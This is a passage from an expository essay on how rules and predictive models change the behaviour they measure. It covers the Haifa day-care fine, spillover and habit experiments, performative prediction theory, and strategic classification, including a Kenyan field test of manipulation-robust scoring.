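| Weeks 9–16 | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled over about a month under the fine and stayed at that level for the four weeks after the fine ended. In the first week of the fine, lateness dipped slightly in centres with and without it, so a manager who reviewed the policy then would have seen no sign of the increase.

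Data from the first four weeks contained no information about fines, because there was no charge for lateness. The designer of a model fitted to those weeks would have had to assume how parents would respond. The usual assumption, that people do less of something when it costs more, would have predicted less lateness under the fine, but lateness rose. Adding data from the weeks with the fine would have corrected that mistake, but the model would still have been wrong about what happened after the fine was removed. A model whose only input is the current fine cannot predict lateness in both January and June, because parents faced no fine in either month but were late more than twice as often in June.

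### Why lateness rose

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. In one, parents are selfish and rational, and they learn from the fine how the centre punishes lateness. Before the fine, a parent did not know what the centre would do about frequent lateness and might have feared that it would expel the child. With that fear, even a parent who values half an hour's delay at 20 shekels will come on time. When the centre announces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent concludes that nothing worse can happen and that being late is worth it. The parent still believes this after the fine is cancelled. This account also fits the gradual rise, as parents would test how the centre reacted to a little more lateness each week.

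A related possibility is that the centres moved from one equilibrium to another. The teacher has to stay if even one child is still waiting, so a second late parent causes almost no extra trouble. Lateness may therefore persist at either a low or a high level. The fine could have moved the centres from the low level to the high one, and cancelling it would not move them back.

The paper is best known for explaining the result through social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour that they should not abuse. Once waiting had a price, it became a service they could buy without guilt. Economists use the term "crowding out" when an incentive weakens a motive that people already had. Gneezy and Rustichini add an experiment in which students answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than students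 who were offered no payment for answers. But crowding out alone does not explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since waiting was then free again. Gneezy and Rustichini had to propose a further norm to explain this, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they concede that needing a separate norm for each finding is unattractive.

Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether the fine changed what parents believed or what they felt they owed. The difference matters to anyone designing the rule. If parents learned that the centre was lenient, then stating the penalty for lateness in the contract from the start should have prevented the problem, and a credible threat of expulsion should cure it. If the fine removed a sense of obligation, a clearer contract would not bring it back. In either case a large enough fine would work, as Gneezy and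 Rustichini accept.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib in 2005, objected that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records in the original day-care study and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. They recorded each family separately and made it possible for Rubinstein to telephone the managers. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and it rose slightly further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had already been late more often. This pattern does not establish the parents' motives, because parents with awkward schedules have the most to gain from being late under any of the proposed explanations.

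The result does not carry over to questionnaires. Asked what they would do in a similar day-care story, online respondents report less lateness under a fine and return to their original answers once it is removed. This casts some doubt on how general the effect is, though respondents who answer only once cannot learn over several weeks how the centre reacts.

### Effects in situations the rule never covered

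A rule can also change behaviour in situations it doesn't cover while it is still in force. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, tested this with 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich. Groups of four played two public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. Each player had 20 points per game, and contributions were multiplied by 2. In some sessions, one game had a rule that anyone who contributed less than the full 20 points lost all their income from that game for the round. The other game never had such a rule.

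Almost everyone obeyed, and contributions in the regulated game averaged 19.95 points. In the unregulated game next to it, players gave an average of 3.4 points more than players in sessions with no rule, a spillover of about 30% of the rule's direct effect. The increase came from people who were already giving something, while the share of players who gave nothing hardly changed. Contributions in the unregulated game still declined over the 20 rounds, but they ended at 6.9 points, compared with 4.3 in the sessions with no rule. A behavioural clone trained on the sessions with no rule would have predicted the lower figure, because the unregulated game itself was the same and only what players were doing on the other half of the screen had changed.

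After the 20 rounds, everyone played one game without a rule with the same group, then another with strangers. Engl and colleagues used these games to measure beliefs and preferences separately. To measure beliefs, they asked participants to guess how much the others would give and paid them for guessing well. To measure preferences, they asked participants to fill in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, in whole points from 0 to 20. Participants who had become more willing to cooperate would enter higher numbers in this table, whereas only becoming more optimistic about other people would not change their entries.

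People who had played under the rule scored higher on both measures, even towards strangers. Their actual contributions were also higher when they played with their old group. With strangers, the difference in contributions was statistically clear only when people's groups had voted on the required contribution, not when the experimenters had imposed it.

The rule seems to have prevented the usual decline in cooperation rather than made people more cooperative than they were at the start. Every participant played a single game at the beginning of the session, before any rule. People who then played under a rule gave about as much at the end as they had in that first game, while people who never had a rule gave less. The measured beliefs may also reflect ordinary learning, since players under the rule had spent 20 rounds watching their group give more in both games.

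The effect is the opposite of what the norm-based account of Haifa would suggest, and the size of the penalties may be part of the reason. Players who broke the rule lost everything they had earned in that game, so nearly all players complied and each saw the others contribute. The Haifa parents could arrive late for the price of a short babysitting job. Engl and colleagues had considered that an imposed rule might provoke resistance where it did not apply, but their results rule this out as the dominant effect, at least in their setting.

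A close variant of the same rule can fail to produce a spillover. In a follow-up with 192 new participants, half played in groups that voted each round between no requirement and a full 20 points, with three votes out of four enough to pass the requirement. Groups chose the full requirement 93% of the time, so contributions in the regulated game were almost as high as before. Yet the spillover was only 0.7 points, not distinguishable from zero. Engl and colleagues tested several possible reasons but could not explain the result. For the other half, the experimenters imposed a requirement that started low and rose over time, copying the average path that groups in the first study had chosen by vote. The spillover averaged 2.0 points and grew as the requirement tightened. A planner could not have predicted these differences from how well people obeyed each version alone.

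### Habits

Some psychologists think this kind of carry-over comes from habit. In their view, people internalise whatever behaviour usually succeeds under the rules they live with, then apply it without much thought where those rules do not reach. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each of two players gains by letting the other down, although both do better if they both cooperate. Some versions rewarded cooperation over time and others did not. Participants then played one-off games, where generosity could bring no later reward, and the version they had played earlier affected how they behaved.

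*From good institutions to good norms* describes a similar test, in which a central authority punished low contributors in a public goods game. Participants who had played under the authority later gave more money to another person than those who had played without it. The authority did not significantly increase their willingness to punish other people's selfishness, except indirectly, because people who gave more also tended to punish more.

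A later one-off game cannot by itself show whether habit or belief is behind a change in behaviour. Someone may give more because giving has become automatic, or because the earlier rounds led them to think people are generally decent. It helps somewhat to use a game in which one person divides money and the recipient makes no decision, because the giver's expectations about the recipient's behaviour can't matter. But the giver may still have formed a new opinion about what is normal.

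If habit is responsible, the spillover should be largest in people who rely on intuition. Engl and colleagues checked this with a short test of questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. Participants who gave the obvious answers showed a larger spillover when the experimenters imposed the full requirement from the start, but not under the other versions of the rule. Engl and colleagues call this evidence suggestive at best. They also measured how readily each person followed a pointless instruction at their own expense, but this did not predict the spillover.

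All these experiments were short. The laboratory sessions lasted a few hours at most, and the first Haifa study followed parents for only four weeks after the fine. The sums were also small in the minimum-wage markets, where participants earned about $40. Falk and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that people reject unfair offers even when as much as three months' income is at stake. But none of these studies shows whether a reservation wage or a habit of giving would still be different a year later.

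Habits from outside the laboratory may wear off too. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes an experiment in which participants faced the same decisions about sharing money with anonymous strangers on two separate visits. The researchers expected people to arrive with generous habits from daily life, where selfishness has consequences, and to lose them with practice in a setting where it has none. Experience did reduce intuitive cooperation. Recordings of first-time players, which designers often use to train behavioural clones, may therefore reflect much that people learned under rules the experiment does not include.

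## A credit-scoring model that changes its borrowers: the theory of performative prediction

Machine learning models often become less accurate once companies start using them. One cause is that people respond to the model, so data from before its release no longer describe them. Companies usually retrain the model on recent data, but people then respond to the new version too. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this cycle settles down and how good the resulting model is. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is called performative because it performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

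The main example is a simulated bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Each record has ten features. In the simulation, applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. The others, such as age, are fixed.

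The bank's model gives each feature a weight, and θ stands for the full list of weights. A positive weight means that a higher value of the feature raises the predicted risk of default. Applicants want a low predicted risk, but changing a feature costs them effort, and the cost rises with the square of the change. An applicant therefore does best by changing each alterable feature from x to

x′ = x − εθ

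Here ε measures how easily applicants can change their features. If ε is 0.2 and the weight on open credit lines is 0.5, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.1 standard deviations. If the bank doubles the weight, they lower it by 0.2. These changes improve applicants' scores but do not affect whether they default, so the bank underestimates its risk.

### Performative risk, stability and optimality

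Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that the bank sees after it deploys model θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a single record z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model θ the bank chooses, so θ affects only the loss. In performative prediction, θ also affects the data, which leads to two standards for a good model. Both use Risk(θ, D(φ)), the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces.

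A model θ_S is performatively stable if, among all models θ, it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). It is then the best model for the data that result from its own use, so a bank that retrains on those data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each model is evaluated on the data that would result from using that model.

A bank can check whether its current model is stable by retraining on the records it already has from that model and seeing whether the model changes. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because the bank would need to know how applicants would respond to every model it has not deployed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that conflicts with their beliefs.

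D(θ) includes every effect of the model on the data. Applicants may learn how the score works, come to resent it or borrow elsewhere, and all of these count as performative shift. The theory can therefore describe any of the changes in the experiments on wages and day care, but it does not distinguish a change in what people know from a change in what they want.

### When retraining settles down

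The process is easiest to follow when the model is a single number. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction θ, and the outcome then has a mean of 10 + 0.5θ. The forecaster starts with a prediction of 0, observes the outcomes, and uses their mean as the next prediction. The last column of the table shows the same process for a stronger response, where the mean is 10 + 1.2θ.

| Retraining | Prediction if the response is 0.5 | Prediction if the response is 1.2 |
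|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 15 | 22 |
| 3rd | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4th | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5th | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With a response of 0.5, each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and 20, the only prediction that equals the mean it produces. With a response of 1.2, a prediction of −50 would be correct, but each retraining increases the distance from it by 20%. People can also react against a prediction. If the mean is 10 − 0.5θ, the predictions run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle at about 6.7.

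Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people respond. If two models differ by 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε, measured as the average distance by which one would have to move the records to turn one dataset into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record or the model changes by 1.
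- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A large γ means that the loss has a sharp minimum.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Suppose they differ by 1 at the start. The data they produce then differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ. Since each loss curves upwards by at least γ, their minimum points, which are the retrained models, are at most εβ/γ apart. If this number is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and repeated rounds bring all models towards the same point. In the forecasting example with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if the response is below 1.

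Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold, even when people hardly respond to the model. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome y is 0.01θ, and the loss is y times θ. For a fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If y is positive, the best θ is −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, and the best θ is then 1. Retraining jumps between the two forever.

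In the credit simulation, retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a reduced version with two alterable features, the model kept swinging back and forth at the larger ε. Retraining also converged at some values of ε above the limit set by the theorem. With γ at about 0.054 and β at 2 or more, the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value in that range. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a slower method, in which the bank takes one small step towards a better model each round. None of the values they tested met the condition for that method, but it still converged when ε was small.

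Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) ran a similar credit simulation in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*. They suggest that the stable model relies less on the features that applicants can manipulate and more on the others. This would explain why retraining can cope with strategic applicants, although the bank loses whatever those features revealed about honest applicants.

These simulations used real people's records but generated their responses with a formula. In the 2020 simulation, every applicant knows the bank's exact weights and adjusts to them optimally, which most borrowers could not do. The simulation also leaves out the bank's own effect on defaults. Perdomo and colleagues note that a high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Real banks also see repayments only from the people they lend to, so their next dataset contains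 no evidence about whether they were right to reject the others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) includes this problem among the feedback loops it reviews.

### Stable rules that are not the best ones

Suppose a planner pays a subsidy s to encourage contributions to a common fund. Contributions are c = 4 + 2s, and welfare is c − 0.5s², where the second term is the cost of the subsidy. A planner who treats contributions as fixed sees only the cost and sets s to 0. Contributions and welfare are then both 4, and no other subsidy looks better on those data, so the rule is stable. A planner who accounts for how contributions respond maximises 4 + 2s − 0.5s² and picks s = 2. Contributions rise to 8 and welfare to 6.

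The better rule is not stable. If the planner re-optimises at s = 2 and treats contributions as fixed at 8, dropping the subsidy appears to raise welfare to 8 by saving its cost. But once the subsidy is gone, contributions and welfare both fall back to 4. Frequent updating would therefore make this planner worse off than leaving the rule alone.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which fits the model to people as they are now, and steering, which moves people towards behaviour that suits the model better. Retraining is meant only for learning, and any steering is accidental. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to the power of digital platforms, which can push customers towards whatever is most profitable.

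A forecaster that can steer outcomes may even do best with a forecast that is deliberately wrong. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a simplified version, an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and the chance rises by one percentage point for every ten added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the event's resulting chance. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the event then has only a 72.5% chance. The average squared error falls slightly, from 0.2006 to 0.2000, because a more likely event is easier to predict. If the event is a loan default, the forecaster reduces its error by causing more people to default.

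Stable and optimal models cannot be far apart when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by 1. In the subsidy example L and γ are both 1 and ε is 2, so the bound is 4, and the actual distance is 2.

An AI planner that trains on behavioural clones will find s = 2 if the clones have learned that contributions rise by 2 for each unit of subsidy. But if a new rule changes people's response function, the clones won't reflect the change until the designers train new ones. The design loop handles such changes only by retraining, so even if it settles on a stable rule, that rule may be far from the best.

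### Can a published forecast be correct?

Economists worried about performative forecasts long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the concern to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and their reactions would make it wrong.

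Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper on election forecasts. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is 90% minus half of the published forecast, because supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. A forecast of 70% produces a share of 55%, and a forecast of 50% produces 65%, but a forecast of 60% produces 60%. A correct forecast must exist whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. On a graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0% to 100%, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal where the two are equal. Rational expectations, which economists adopted in response to the Lucas critique, rest on the same idea of a forecast that remains correct after everyone has acted on it.

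The 1954 argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but it gives no practical way to find one and fails if people's response to the forecast has jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed both limits for forecasts that change people's outcomes but not their recorded features. A forecaster can always learn predictions that are very nearly calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time. This requires choosing at random between several prediction rules. The guarantee can also cover many subgroups at once, and the forecaster does not need to know how people respond.

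Calibrated forecasts can still be very poor. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a random choice between 50% and very slightly more is right on average. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would be one point too low, but its average squared error would be only 0.01 because the event would almost never happen.

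Accuracy also has little to do with whether a forecast does any good. Fybish and Susnjak give two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct. If a model predicts readmission, the hospital may arrange extra care, so the patient stays well and the prediction looks wrong. The second forecast is self-defeating but far more useful than the first, self-fulfilling one. Perdomo notes that the loss can reward good outcomes instead of accurate predictions. The designer of a tax or sharing rule already does this by maximising welfare.

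### Responses that jump

The original convergence theorem assumes that similar models produce similar data. This assumption often fails when an institution acts on a cutoff. For example, some American schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff and substantially change that student's likelihood of graduating.

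There may then be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app does the same if it sends all drivers to the empty road and then, when that road fills up, sends them all back.

Even without jumps, a stable model can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard when the response is only slightly stronger than the threshold for convergence. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no fast general method for finding it is known. Computing the equilibrium of a game is the standard example.

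Farina and Perdomo get around both difficulties by letting the institution choose randomly among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, which update a model every round. Over many rounds, such an algorithm's average loss comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model, so it also holds if the data come from people who respond to the model. If the institution then draws one of the past models at random for each person, no single replacement would do much better on the resulting data, so the mixture is approximately stable however abruptly people respond.

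Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, can be enough to make the predictions settle. In the example with the cutoff at 0.5, a forecaster who starts at 0 and then predicts the average of all outcomes so far will predict 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The swings die out around 0.5, which is the optimal prediction. In general, though, a stable mixture of models can be as far from optimal as a single stable model.

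The method suits a credit score better than a tax because it assumes that people respond to the particular model the institution has drawn at random. Someone who must decide how much to work before learning which tax schedule applies would respond to all the possible schedules and their probabilities, and the guarantee would not cover that response.

### When the rule also changes what happens next

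Many rules affect future conditions as well as present behaviour. A fishing quota, for example, changes both this year's catch and next year's stock. Reinforcement learning describes such problems with states, actions, a reward for each action, and transition probabilities that determine the next state. A policy is a plan for choosing actions in each state. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) allow the rewards and transition probabilities to depend on the policy in use. A recommender system, for instance, changes both who its users are and how they interact with it. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment it brings about, with that environment held fixed. It is optimal if it earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment that policy would bring about.

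The two can differ even with one state and two actions. Suppose a policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and that the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b. Whenever θ is above 0, b has the higher reward, so retraining leads to a policy that always chooses b and receives 0.5 per step. A policy with θ = 0.25 would average 0.525 per step, because choosing a more often raises the reward for b.

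Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty can be so large that rewards would have almost no influence on the policy. For example, in a problem with ten states, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before), the total discounted reward is at most 10. If the sensitivities of rewards and transitions are both only 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about 197,000. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

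*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation. Retraining searches for a better policy as if the current environment were fixed. Chen and Huang's algorithm instead deploys slightly different policies and compares their results, so its estimate of which changes are improvements includes the environment's response. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in policy, that every state be visited regularly, and that a bonus for random behaviour be strong enough to outweigh the shifts in the environment. With a human population, each comparison would mean trying out new rules on people and waiting for them to respond.

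Mandal's *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) examines whether random mixtures remove the need for a smooth response here too. They do so only for a weaker, local kind of stability, which roughly means that no small adjustment to the policies would improve the results. An algorithm can always reach local stability, even if the environment responds with jumps. Global stability compares the mixture with every alternative policy, and sometimes no mixture can achieve it.

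Mandal's counterexample is a chain of steps, and a run earns a reward only if it survives all of them. Each step offers a safe action and a risky one. Which action is safe depends on the environment, and each policy always runs in the environment where it does worse. Suppose there are ten steps and the risky action ends the run half the time. A policy that chooses at random completes 5.6% of its runs. Suppose data are then collected from a mix of policies very close to this one, so that each environment comes up half the time. In these data, changing the action at a single step gains nothing, because the extra safety in one environment cancels the extra risk in the other. But always choosing the first action would have completed every run in one environment and almost none in the other, or about 50% overall. A planner who switched to that policy because of these data would get the environment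 where it almost always fails.

Mandal also shows that a planner can get close to global stability if the transition probabilities stay within a narrow range, even if they change abruptly within it. But the remaining gap may be large. With a discount factor of 0.9 and transitions within 0.01 of a fixed reference, the proof allows a gap of up to 9, when the total reward cannot exceed 10. The corresponding lower bound, for algorithms with limited data, is only about 0.01, so it is still unclear how much of the gap is unavoidable.

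### Populations with memory

In the basic theory, a given model produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it and whatever model came before. The Haifa day-care centres did not meet this condition, because lateness was much more common after the fine was removed than before it was introduced.

Carry-over of this kind can change where retraining ends. In the forecasting example, suppose the first prediction above 15 permanently raises the outcome's mean from 10 + 0.5θ to 12 + 0.5θ. Retraining then settles at 24 instead of 20. If the forecaster starts again from 0, the predictions go 12, 18, 21 and so on, approaching 24 again. The original stable point no longer exists, and the forecaster could not have learned from data collected before the change that it could disappear.

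Slow adaptation causes a different error. Suppose the full response is 0.5, but only a tenth of it appears before the forecaster retrains. The predictions settle near 10.5, and the forecaster stops updating because retraining appears to have converged. As people finish adapting, the mean outcome rises to about 15.3, and further retraining would take the predictions to 20. A bank or government that retrains every month can make this mistake if people need a year to understand a new rule.

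Theorists have extended the framework to populations whose response depends on past models or that adjust gradually to the current one. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures also covers data that depend on the full history of models. But stability still depends on how alternatives perform on the data that this history produced. If a planner's first rule made people less cooperative, the planner could reach a rule that is stable for the less cooperative population, and the data would not show that a different first rule would have led to a better one.

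## People who know an algorithm is scoring them or learning from them

In the simulated bank, a formula determined how applicants responded to the credit score. Real applicants can respond only if they know or guess that an algorithm is scoring them. They may then change their behaviour to get a better result from the current rule, which researchers call gaming. If the designers are still collecting data, people may also do this to influence the rule that will be based on it.

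### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call the study of gaming strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In the model, an institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether changing the information the institution sees about them is worth the effort or expense. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to its move first, anticipating the other's response.

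Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose natural score is 60 or more. Acceptance is worth $100 to an applicant, and raising the score costs $10 a point. Anyone less than 10 points short of the cutoff will make up the difference, so a cutoff of 60 lets in people with natural scores down to about 50. A cutoff of 70 keeps out people who start below 60, because reaching it would cost them more than acceptance is worth. But people who start between 60 and 70 now have to spend up to $100 to be accepted, even though the lender already wanted to accept them.

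Now suppose that half the applicants pay $20 a point, so they can raise their scores by only 5 points. With a cutoff of 70, the lender rejects people in this group with natural scores between 60 and 65. With a cutoff of 65, it accepts people from the other group who started at 55. No single cutoff sorts both groups correctly, so the lender needs to know how much the cost of gaming varies between people, as well as its average.

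Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They also gave a fast method for certain kinds of cost. Most later work has also been theoretical and assumes the costs are known.

### Measuring the cost of changing behaviour

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) measured these costs in a field experiment in Nairobi, used them to design rules, and tested the rules on people. Their 1,557 participants installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. The app imitated Kenya's digital lenders, which grant small loans based on similar data. Gaming is a problem for these lenders. One fraudster spent months working out a lender's approval patterns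 with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

In each of the first 19 weeks, the app gave every participant a random challenge. About a third of participants had a control week, in which nothing they did affected their pay. The others had a reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about three US cents) for each text sent after 6 p.m. or 10 shillings for each call received during working hours. The reward sizes were also random, and a few were negative, meaning that participants lost money for each action. Because the rewards were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to them.

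They summarised the responses with a simple model:

observed behaviour = x + C⁻¹β

Here x is the person's natural behaviour, β is the list of weights in the rule, and C describes how costly each behaviour is to change. For a single behaviour with weight β and cost c, a shift of s earns the person βs and costs them ½cs², so the best shift is β/c. If the weight is 2 and the cost is 4, the person shifts by 0.5, which earns 1 and costs 0.5. A shift of 1 would earn 2 and cost 2, for no net gain.

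The borrowers in the credit simulation followed the same formula, with ε in place of 1/c. But that simulation used one ε for every alterable feature and every person, while the Kenyan estimates differ enormously between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
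| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is derived from the model. Complex measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were even harder to change. Gaming the algorithm was about twice as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for one at the 10th. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others, but most of the variation had no such visible explanation.

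### How the robust rule uses these costs

An ordinary prediction rule uses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the weights that would best fit people's behaviour after they responded to those weights. For each candidate set of weights, β, their method calculates how much each person's behaviour would shift, C⁻¹β, and measures the error on the shifted data.

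Gaming harms such a prediction only when people game by different amounts, because the rule can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. Suppose a planner wants to predict y, which equals a person's natural behaviour x, and x has a variance of 1. Half the people cannot change their behaviour, while the others shift it by twice the rule's weight. With a weight of 1, the second group raise their scores by 2. Even after the planner subtracts the average shift of 1, the mean squared error is 1, which is as bad as ignoring the behaviour.

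With a weight of β, the mean squared error in this example is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the information lost by using a smaller weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. Their sum is smallest at a weight of about 0.59, where the error is 0.29.

Repeated retraining would settle at a weight of about 0.68 instead, with an error of 0.32. The planner would not stay at 0.59, because the data produced there make a weight of 0.74 look best. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, describe the same gap between stable and optimal rules in a general model of manipulable data. A designer who can commit to a rule should make it less sensitive to the data than the stable one, and must then resist the temptation to put more weight on the data. They suggest that a search engine or a government that targets aid may be able to commit. Competing lenders probably can't, since each gains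 by using whatever predicts best today.

A smaller weight looks like the result of regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. The standard rules in Kenya used a version called LASSO, which pushes the least useful weights to zero. But LASSO measures usefulness from natural behaviour and doesn't account for how hard each behaviour is to change. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the more predictive of two behaviours was also much easier to change. As the penalty grew, LASSO dropped the other behaviour first, leaving a rule that depended entirely on the one that was easier to game. The robust method instead shifted weight towards the behaviour that was harder to change. The two approaches are similar only when every behaviour is equally hard to change, in which case the robust method acts much like ridge regression, another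 form of regularisation.

The rules for predicting income show the difference. The standard rule paid 0.63 shillings per call made, deducted 0.40 per text sent and added 0.07 per text received. The robust rule paid 0.54 per call and deducted only 0.11 per text sent. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

If the people a rule is meant to find are better at gaming it than others, their exaggerated behaviour helps to identify them. In a simulation of this case, gaming reduced the standard rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and the robust rule reduced it to 10.4 by using this extra information. When the same people were worse at gaming, the standard rule's error rose to 80.1 and the robust rule's to 29.5.

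### What disclosure cost

The test phase ran for eight weeks, one of which the researchers lost to a server failure. The app now offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners or highly intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned whether the standard or the robust rule set the payment and whether the participant could see it. Participants who could see the rule received the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Once participants had seen the rule for a characteristic, they never received a challenge for that characteristic with the rule hidden.

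The researchers measured how far each payment was from what the person should have received given their true characteristic. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), averaged over all the rules.

| Error in dollars | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for gaming | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| Rule in use, kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use, disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

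Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The increase usually cited for the robust rule is 9.3%, but this compares the disclosed robust rule with the secret standard rule. That comparison is relevant to a lender that now relies on secrecy and is considering a switch to a robust, public rule. The disclosed robust rule's error was about 11% higher than that of its own secret version. When both rules were public, the robust one was 11% more accurate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was much too uncertain to support a conclusion.

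Secrecy seems to have worked partly because people guessed the rules wrong. The standard income rule penalised sending texts, but participants who could not see it sent slightly more, though the increase could have been due to chance. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when it was secret, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed.

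The model correctly predicted that disclosure would hurt the standard rule more than the robust one. With the final cost estimates, it predicted an error of $4.03 for the disclosed robust rule, which was close, and $7.81 for the disclosed standard rule, which was far too high. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that people can easily game, rather than by predicting exactly how much people will game them. A rough model of human behaviour may therefore be enough for a planner to rule out the worst candidates.

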